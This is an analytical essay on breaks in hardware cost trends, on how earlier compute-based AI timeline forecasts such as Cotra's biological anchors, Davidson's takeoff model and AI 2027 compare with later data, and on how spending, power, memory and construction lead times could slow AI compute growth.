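People write about SRAM and disk prices partly because these trends broke, so a random sample of hardware trends would probably contain fewer breaks. But long averages hide earlier changes, which makes breaks look rarer than they are. Hard disks, the only series here with a detailed price history, had three changes of rate instead of one.

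The six breaks are also far from independent. Improvements in disk price and density slowed for the same reason, and the other four breaks involve the growing difficulty of shrinking circuits or powering them, so there may have been only two or three separate events. Forecasters who model several hardware trends should therefore expect them to slow down together more often than the frequency for a single trend would imply if the trends were independent.

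All six breaks happened between 2010 and 2018. This could mean that trends become more likely to break as they approach physical limits, or it could reflect where the data happen to start. All six were slowdowns, but trends can also speed up. The disk price trend sped up by a factor of 1.8 around 1990, just short of the first rule's threshold, and training compute sped up around 2010 because developers decided to spend more.

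At a rate of one break per trend every 30 to 60 years, most ten-year forecasts would not encounter a break, which is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's view that breaks do not prevent useful forecasts. But a 15% to 30% risk per decade is too large to ignore when everything else depends on a single trend.

### How one component can replace another

A computer's speed can keep growing after one of its components stalls. For a machine with many identical cores,

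$$\text{speed} = f \times N \times w,$$

where $f$ is the clock speed, $N$ is the number of cores and $w$ is the number of operations each core completes per cycle. Suppose that total speed grows 1.8× a year and clock speed grows 1.3×. Cores and operations per cycle then have to supply the remaining 1.8/1.3, or about 1.4×. If clock speed stops growing, they have to supply the full 1.8×. The trend in total speed looks unbroken only if engineers can speed up progress elsewhere by that much.

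They managed this for about a decade, as the record of supercomputers shows. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* describes several methods. One is to add circuits for a particular job. Google's AI chips, for example, pass numbers through a grid of simple multipliers, which suits multiplying large tables of numbers. Another is to save energy by moving data less. IBM put an AI engine inside the processor of its Z mainframes, so a bank can check a transaction for fraud without sending the data to another device.

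Lower precision is the substitute that has helped AI most. Steven Woo of the chip company Rambus says in the same article that AI developers who run short of energy or bandwidth treat this as a software problem and train their models to work with less precise numbers. The supercomputer El Capitan does about nine times as many operations a second when most of the work can use lower precision. It reaches 1.8 billion billion on the standard TOP500 test, which requires 64-bit results, and 16.7 billion billion on a related test that allows lower precision for most of the work.

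But this gain is available only once. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the number of bits three times, which makes a chip about eight times as fast. Spread over ten years, that is 23% a year. If raw speed per dollar grew by 40% a year over the same period, all other improvements together would account for only 14% a year. After the last halving, growth would drop to 14% unless other improvements sped up or new ones were found.

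Designers have also found ways around the stall in SRAM scaling. AMD's 2023 desktop chips for gamers carry extra SRAM on a separate piece of silicon, made with the older and cheaper 7-nanometer process and stacked with a 5-nanometer processor. This adds memory without taking up space on the more expensive 5-nanometer silicon. Stacking does not shrink the memory cells, so cost still limits how much SRAM a designer can add.

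Some stalls can only be overcome by switching to a different product. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) plots what a million dollars bought particle physics laboratories over three decades. Disk capacity per dollar rose at close to the same rate as computing power, but the number of times per second that a disk could find and read a piece of data hardly changed in twenty years, because the platters kept spinning at the same speed. Users who needed fast access had to switch to flash memory, which then cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte.

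### Does a broader metric hide the failure?

It is easy to defend a failed trend by substituting another metric. When clock speeds stall, a defender can point to transistor counts. When transistors stop getting cheaper, the defender can switch to operations per dollar, and then to operations per dollar at lower precision. Something in computing is always improving quickly, so a "law" whose metric can be switched after every failure can never be wrong, and its survival is no evidence that the next forecast will succeed.

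This objection is hard to answer for Moore's law in the loose sense. Even when a metric keeps its name, what it measures can change. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from the separately packaged transistors of the past, though both count as one unit in a cost series. Similarly, a 4-bit multiplication and a 64-bit one each count as one "operation" but are not equally useful.

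The objection is weaker when the forecaster has chosen the metric in advance and for a reason. Someone planning an archive in 2009 needed cheap disk space, and the later success of flash memory in laptops would not have made up for the broken disk trend. Someone predicting how much computation a training budget will buy needs to forecast operations per dollar, at whatever precision works for training. Clock speed was never the right metric for that purpose, so a forecaster who uses operations per dollar is not hiding a failure by leaving out the collapse of the clock speed trend.

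The physicists' purchase records track computation per dollar over three decades, so people did not invent the metric to rescue Moore's law. In those records, the processing power that a dollar bought doubled about every 1.3 years, or grew 70% a year, though the physicists noted that their data did not rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010. GPUs improved by 32% a year between 2006 and 2021, and AI chips have improved by 49% a year since 2023. In logarithmic terms, these rates are about half and three-quarters of the physicists' rate, but the ratios are rough because the buyers and products differ. They suggest that parallel processing, specialized chips and lower precision made up for much, but not all, of what computing lost when improvements in its components stalled.

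## How have earlier AI forecasts based on compute turned out?

Forecasters who based AI timelines on compute have erred in both directions. The best-documented case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which came fairly close on chip prices and spending. Its largest error was about algorithms rather than hardware. Cotra expected algorithms to improve far more slowly than they did, which made the forecast too late. Nobody has yet built the AI that Cotra was forecasting, so the date can't be checked yet, but there is now enough data to check the growth rates behind it.

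### Computers as fast as a brain

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by 2030. The hardware came earlier than he expected. By 2017, a $700 graphics card could do 11 trillion operations a second.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a much higher figure, 20 quadrillion operations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020. A $700 graphics card from 2020 performed about 30 trillion, so $1,000 bought nearly 500 times less than he had forecast. GPU price-performance had been growing 32% a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take 22 years. Counting lower-precision operations would shorten that time but not eliminate it.

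Hardware improved faster than Moravec forecast, but the AI he expected did not arrive with it. One reason is that the brain's speed indicates how much computing power is needed to run a mind, not to train one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A computer running at Moravec's 10 trillion operations a second would have needed more than 300 years to do that.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

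In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a study of the largest training runs since 2012. The compute used in these runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months (11.5× a year).

If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, such a trend multiplies the cost of the largest run by about eight each year. At that rate, the cost would have risen from $5 million in 2018 to $1.5 trillion by 2024. In 2018, Ryan Carey calculated for AI Impacts that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on how much someone was willing to spend. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET also argued that rising costs would soon slow the trend.

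They were right that the pace could not last. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's data, had used in 2017. The 3.4-month trend implied an increase of more than 500-fold. (AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, which makes the slowdown look sharper than it was.)

Training compute for frontier language models has still grown 5× a year since 2020, which in logarithmic terms is about two-thirds of the rate OpenAI measured. Extrapolating the 2018 trend to February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, gives a training run of about 10³¹ FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably used a few times 10²⁶, so the extrapolation was tens of thousands of times too high. A forecast that the largest runs would stay the size of AlphaGo Zero's would have been about a thousand times too low.

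### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's report, written for Open Philanthropy, asks when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out the method in steps, starting from the brain. With Cotra's main assumptions filled in, they are:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
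2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement each year as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
4. Project how much compute a dollar will buy. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years, which is a gain of 1.32× a year.
5. Project how much a developer will spend on one training run. Cotra expected $1 billion by 2025, then a doubling every two years until the cost reached a set share of the economy.

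Step 2 is the hardest, and Cotra handles it with biological anchors. The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is the computation done by all animal nervous systems during evolution. This comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

Between these, Cotra put most of the weight on anchors that imagine a neural network about as computationally demanding as a brain. Its training compute is

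$$R = F \times H \times N,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the network does per second of experience, $H$ is the seconds of experience in one training example, and $N$ is the number of examples. Nobody knew what $H$ should be, so Cotra used short, medium and long versions, ranging from seconds to years.

Each anchor gives a probability distribution for the requirement, not a single number. If anchor $i$ has weight $w_i$ and requirement $R_i$, and $E_t$ is the effective compute that a developer can afford in year $t$, then

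$$\Pr(\text{affordable by year } t) = \sum_i w_i \, \Pr(R_i \le E_t).$$

The probability reached 50% shortly after 2050.

### Scoring the growth rates

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the inputs with what had happened since. He drew on a report card by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) gives growth rates somewhat different from Alexander's, so the table shows both. The expected rates for training compute come from dividing effective compute by algorithmic progress.

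| Yearly growth | Expected, according to Alexander | Measured, according to Alexander | Expected in Davidson's model, according to Crox | Measured, according to Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 2.0× | About 4× |
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 1.2× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 2.5× | 12× |

By Alexander's figures, algorithms account for just over three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Five years of growth at 10.7× a year, instead of the expected 3.6×, leaves effective compute more than 200 times higher than expected. Reaching that level at the expected rate would have taken over four more years.

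Cotra's hardware assumption held up well. The assumed gain of 1.32× a year is a little below the 1.43× implied by Epoch AI's latest data, and the difference explains less than a tenth of the gap in effective compute. Cotra's spending forecast was also within a small factor of Epoch AI's estimate. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, as cited by Crox, is $400 million. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did much worse on spending, although they had two more years of data. Even the high end of their range for 2025 was about $70 million.

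Alexander also calls Davidson's spending and hardware inputs close, which seems generous. In Davidson's starting values, spending on training grew 1.9× a year and hardware efficiency improved very slowly. Epoch AI had measured spending growth of 2.6× a year by 2025. Every major input was too low. Algorithms were the largest error, but they account for only 56% of the shortfall on Crox's figures.

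### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

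Cotra then lowered this rate to about 30% a year. Researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark like image classification but not yet for transformative AI, so Cotra expected slower progress there. Transformative AI might also need advances on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

The paper's rate of progress was too low, and the adjustment lowered it further. In logarithmic terms, the adjustment caused about 30% of the error and the paper's rate caused the rest. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, but frontier developers work on the hardest tasks their models can do.

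The measured rate of 200% a year, a threefold gain, is less certain than the hardware figures. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same rate but attributes it to better data as well as better training methods. Crox notes that some improvements work for only one family of models, which would make the estimate too high. Others, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help more at large scale, which would make the estimate too low.

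A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less innocent explanation. Social pressure may have fixed the rough answer in advance, so that if Cotra had used a higher rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one available. That isn't quite right, because Cotra also cited a 2013 study by Katja Grace of six other areas, though it suggested similar or slower progress. The reader argued more convincingly that in 2022 Cotra brought the median date forward to 2040 through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms. The model could clearly have given other answers, but that doesn't show that social pressure determined Cotra's answer, and it is hard to think of evidence that would.

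### What Davidson added

Cotra's model treats transformative AI as arriving all at once, when training it becomes affordable. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over work gradually and speeds up its own development as it does. Davidson counts a task as one AI can automate if organizations would profit from using AI to do it and could make the necessary changes within a year.

The model's central quantity is the gap in effective compute between partial and full automation. Besides the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% of tasks, Davidson estimates another two between 1% and 20%. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and algorithms improve faster. Investors also raise spending sharply once AI can do enough for them to "wake up" to its value. For algorithms, each doubling of research inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so

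$$\text{growth in efficiency} = (\text{growth in inputs})^{1.25}.$$

Davidson put input growth at about 19% a year, which gives 1.19¹·²⁵, or 1.24× a year. To match the measured 3× a year, Crox had to raise input growth to 2.4× a year.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them. Alexander says Davidson's changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives 2040 for the online version of the model.

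### How the corrected date gets to 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But that result requires both corrected growth rates and a lower estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation, which Crox cut from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

The next table separates the two changes. Its last column gives the simple waiting time, $\log(R/E_0)/\log g$, without any feedback from AI to research and investment, starting from Crox's estimate of 10²⁷ effective FLOP for the best models at the end of 2024.

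| Inputs | Full automation in Davidson's model | Simple calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth, original requirement | 2040 | 2047 |
| Corrected growth, original requirement | Late 2034 | 2033 |
| Original growth, lower requirement | 2032 | 2038 |
| Corrected growth, lower requirement | Late 2028 | 2029 |

Correcting the growth rates alone moves the model's date by about five and a half years. The lower requirement alone moves it by eight. (The "2030" is an average over several scenarios, some of which have progress slowing down.)

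The correction to the growth rates is better supported than the correction to the compute requirement. Epoch AI measured the growth rates, whereas Crox inferred the lower requirement from a judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Adding most of Davidson's six orders of magnitude to the compute used for those systems gives a requirement of 2 × 10³². Crox cites tests in which AI systems did as well as human researchers given about four hours, but concedes that the true share could have been 0.25% or 15%, either of which would change the date substantially. The change from 2034 to 2028 is therefore a new forecast rather than a measured error in the old one. Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which all tasks are automated by the end of 2026, already looks too early.

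Cotra's requirement is equally hard to score. The choice of time horizon seems to matter more than Alexander suggests. Going from examples one second long to examples one day long multiplies the requirement by 86,400, which takes almost nine years to make up at the growth Cotra expected and nearly five at the measured rate. Alexander argues that differences between the time horizons hardly register on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and that the choice of anchors turned out to matter little because the extreme ones cancel out and the plausible ones lie near the average.

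Alexander also compares the horizons with measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems. By early 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a skilled human most of a day, so tasks of a few seconds were clearly not enough for transformative AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because METR measures the length of a finished task, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example.

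### Was the forecast just Moore's law in disguise?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model essentially rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. If it does, a developer can eventually afford any amount of compute, even enough to simulate evolution, so the elaborate anchors have little effect on the forecast. In a related 2022 criticism, reproduced in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Matthew Barnett wrote that the model makes transformative AI likely this century because it assumes decades of fast progress in both hardware and algorithms.

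Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model was still useful for turning its assumptions into a date. Moore's law has also mattered little so far, because higher spending and better algorithms have driven most of the growth.

The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead a forecast looks, because chips matter more over longer periods. At 1.32× a year, cheaper chips add 1.2 orders of magnitude in ten years and 3.6 in 30 years, almost a third of the twelve that Alexander says the model had to cross.

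Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong parts of the model. The forecast for algorithms turned out to be the least accurate input, and Cotra's final probabilities didn't reflect how uncertain it was. According to Alexander, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast, partly because, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, the model used fixed growth rates.

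### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue he wrote with an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy. He argued that the first system to reach human-level ability would probably use compute in a way nobody could yet describe, so numbers based on brains and existing neural networks would not apply to it. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake, because even if the biology was right, Moravec could not have known how much intelligence a given amount of compute would produce.

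Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast did almost exactly that.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed today's methods would be the ones to succeed. The argument was that once someone can afford a brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. This makes the result a "soft upper bound" on the date, a reading Karnofsky defends at more length in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

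Karnofsky's median forecast was 40 years away, and some people who used the same report arrived at 15 or less, so these forecasts didn't all fall at the 30 years that Platt's law predicts. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressive, given that the technology had no roadmap. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec will have been off by 10 to 20 years over four decades, and "a few decades away" will have been a reasonable forecast for much of that time.

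Reading the forecast as an upper bound on when AI will arrive answers the criticism that it is too late. But an upper bound doesn't rule out AI arriving much sooner, so it is little use to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare. Cotra's report, however, recommends treating its probabilities as a rough central estimate, because other considerations might push the date back. As a central estimate, the forecast looks too late.

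Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. In the dialogue, he guessed that scaling up the GPT design with existing training methods would stop paying off at around the level of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and Alexander counts this, along with the steady progress of the past six years, in Cotra's favor. But this is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's guess, because since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Still, it raised ability without a matching rise in training compute, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky said would upset the calculation.

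Yudkowsky did better on the date. He argued that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones long before 2050. So far the first looks more likely, although he had expected the second.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects the compute behind the scenario from the supply chain instead of extrapolating one trend. It projects that each year chips will become 1.35× as efficient and manufacturers will produce 1.65× as much chip area.

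The second figure is based on two bottlenecks, advanced packaging (which joins processors to their memory) and the fast memory itself. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, but used a lower growth rate because the products were getting harder to make. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives about 2.2× a year, enough to increase the world's stock of AI chips from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

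| Quantity | Forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% of running chips (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year |
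| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably little larger than GPT-4.5 |

Most of these forecasts were close or slightly low. The figures for 2026 are incomplete but suggest the same pattern. Dean expected manufacturers to produce 25 million H100-equivalents that year. If Nvidia kept the 60% share Dean estimated for 2024, all other suppliers together would produce 2.5 million a quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, just one of those suppliers, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter.

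The exception is the largest training run. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, which finished before the forecast came out, although secrecy makes this very uncertain. Developers had the chips but used them for other things. Dean assumed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 60% of that, or 24% of the total, for the initial training of its next large model. The $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is only about 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute in 2024. A forecaster can therefore predict hardware correctly but get training compute wrong by misjudging how developers divide their chips among different uses.

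The group graded overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Giving each of the 15 graded predictions equal weight raises the average to 75%, because seven of them concern compute, where the forecast did well. Compute arrived roughly on schedule but some of the expected results came late, which is the reverse of Cotra's error. For instance, the best score on a test of software engineering was 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The group says that most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how much ability a given amount of compute will produce.

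The group assessed its own work over less than a year, and its conclusion may already be out of date. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also extrapolated effective compute, and predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with the other four undecided. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was a judgment about competition rather than compute.

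## What could slow the growth of AI compute now?

Money and construction time will probably slow the growth of AI compute before physical limits do. Spending on chips and data centers can't keep rising at its present rate much beyond 2030, and electricity supply is likely to fall behind demand around the same time. Silicon chips could keep getting more energy-efficient until about 2040.

### Three growth rates that are easy to confuse

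The world's installed compute, the compute of a leading developer and the compute in the largest training run are growing at different rates.

| Quantity | Latest growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World's installed AI compute | 3× | 2025 |
| World's installed AI compute | 2.6× | Latest full year, published November 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute | About 4× a year | 2024 and 2025 |
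| Largest single data center | 3.3× a year | Since August 2024 |
| Largest training runs | 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |

The drop in installed compute growth from 3× to 2.6× in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* probably reflects the earlier slowdown in chip sales growth after 2023, not a new slowdown. When sales grow at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at that rate too. Installed compute tripled in 2025, so if the total was one unit at the end of 2024, buyers added two units in 2025. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or five units, the total will go from three to eight, or 2.7× growth.

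Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute keeps growing 4× a year while the world's total grows 2.5×, they will use half of the total by the end of 2027 and all of it by mid-2029. From then on, their compute could grow no faster than the total, even if the chip industry met every target.

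The figure for training runs is the least certain, because most developers have stopped publishing the necessary details. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though that model was released in July 2025. On a trend of 5× a year, the largest run should now be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), but a reply to that post notes that its strongest models may be exceptions.

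A hardware shortage doesn't explain the gap. The largest data center now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 30% utilization, it could do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, seven times what it took to train Grok 4. Developers seem to be either using their chips for other things or keeping their largest runs secret.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Their length has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Beyond nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If everything else stayed the same, training compute would then grow 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

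### How long can spending keep rising?

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Each year, AI chips also deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar as the year before. Together, these increases multiply to about 2.5× a year, the growth rate of chip sales. Spending therefore accounts for more than half of the growth in logarithmic terms.

If capital spending on AI reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing by 70% a year, it will reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, more than 4% of current annual world output. For total AI compute to grow 4× a year, the rate the leading developers are used to, spending would need to grow 2.7× a year and reach about $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

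Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The paper projects 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, with more under construction. This buildout would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification or highways took. Even that would be a slowdown, because if the five largest spenders alone kept raising their budgets by 70% a year, their cumulative spending would pass $10.3 trillion during 2030.

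Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that this would happen in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending at this pace, the companies would have to borrow.

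Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion. They also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%, a higher rate partly because this debt is repaid last.

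Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. That is up to twenty times the size of the first deal, in which Broadcom could owe as much as $29 billion. Guarantees on the same terms for the whole program would total roughly half a trillion dollars, although each one shrinks as the developer pays. Lenders probably wouldn't consider the last guarantees as safe as the first. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements raise debt, hide obligations and leave investors dependent on a few tenants and on chips that become outdated.

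The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, concludes that capital is already the main bottleneck, which is the opposite of Epoch AI's conclusion. Both may be right about different borrowers, because a developer backed by Google and Broadcom can borrow on terms that a smaller cloud company can't get.

The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026), and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

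A fall in share prices takes time to affect the amount of compute, because companies have already committed much of the money. Anthropic's lenders, for example, are releasing their money in about 16 stages, with $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. For now the sell-off is a one-time shock, and it would change the growth rate of compute only if lenders withdrew for several years. The size of the economy puts a lasting limit on spending, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

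Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. In the example above, buyers added five units in 2026, bringing the total to eight. With the same budget and better chips, they would add about 7.5 units in 2027, and the total would grow 1.9×. If they halved their budgets, it would grow 1.5×.

### Power and permission to build

AI chips and the data centers around them drew around 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2026, about the peak demand of New York State. If compute grows 2.5× a year and energy efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, power demand grows about 1.85× a year and would reach around 650 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The United States uses less than 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so this growth rate will almost certainly fall before then.

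Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of 183 gigawatts of US AI capacity by 2032 gives an idea of how far growth could slow. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That suggests the country had a little over 20 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025. To reach 183 gigawatts by 2032, capacity would have to grow 35% to 40% a year, and with efficiency gains compute would grow 1.8× to 1.9× a year. That capacity would still use about as much electricity as all American homes do now.

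The power shortage is mostly a lack of grid connections, equipment and permits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) names grid capacity and permitting as domestic constraints that make the American lead in computing fragile. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, while developers can finish a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. Developers can often get around the shortage by spending more. Buildings and power equipment make up about a third of a data center campus's cost, so doubling their price would raise the total by only about a third.

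Developers can also spread their demand over several sites. Anthropic's partners are building at five, each with 168 to 430 megawatts of computing equipment, and some of the site owners had already secured power connections. Using several sites works well for serving users but is harder for a single training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The record for power at a single site has still doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so any effect of these shortages on the largest projects is hard to see yet.

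Local opponents can slow construction through the same permits. Reuters also reported that investors wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the November midterms would slow data-center construction. When one county refuses a permit, the project moves elsewhere and is delayed by some months. A national restriction would be much more serious because so much of the world's compute is in one country. It could take effect faster than any shortage of turbines, though a later government could repeal it.

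### Chips and the memory beside them

Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, not the factories that make processors. High-bandwidth memory consists of DRAM chips stacked to deliver data faster.

Supply can expand quickly while some part of the industry has spare capacity. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled in three months.

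Memory has much less slack. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI buyers' orders and supply agreements now take about half of all memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. Makers of cheap phones are in effect giving up memory to data centers.

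AI buyers already take half of the world's memory. Taking the other half would double their supply, but the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5× in a year. Chip designers can stretch the supply somewhat by using less memory per operation. Once AI buyers have all the memory, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand production.

A manufacturer needs about two years to expand memory production if it can add machines to an existing plant, and four or five if it has to build a new one. These are Epoch AI's estimates for processor plants, but memory plants need similar buildings and equipment. Decisions to expand made when prices started rising in late 2025 should therefore ease the shortage somewhat in late 2027 and more around 2030. IDC expects phone and computer shipments to fall again in 2027, which fits this timing.

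High memory prices are most likely temporary, since memory makers have long overbuilt after shortages. But AI can no longer grow by taking over existing memory plants, and that part of the slowdown will last.

### Does every tenfold increase add a year?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that lead times alone would slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows what AI a thousandfold increase in compute would produce, so investors won't pay for one all at once. They fund a larger cluster, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Larger clusters take longer to build, so investors wait longer between decisions.

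| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
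| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay estimates from this table that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, somebody would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

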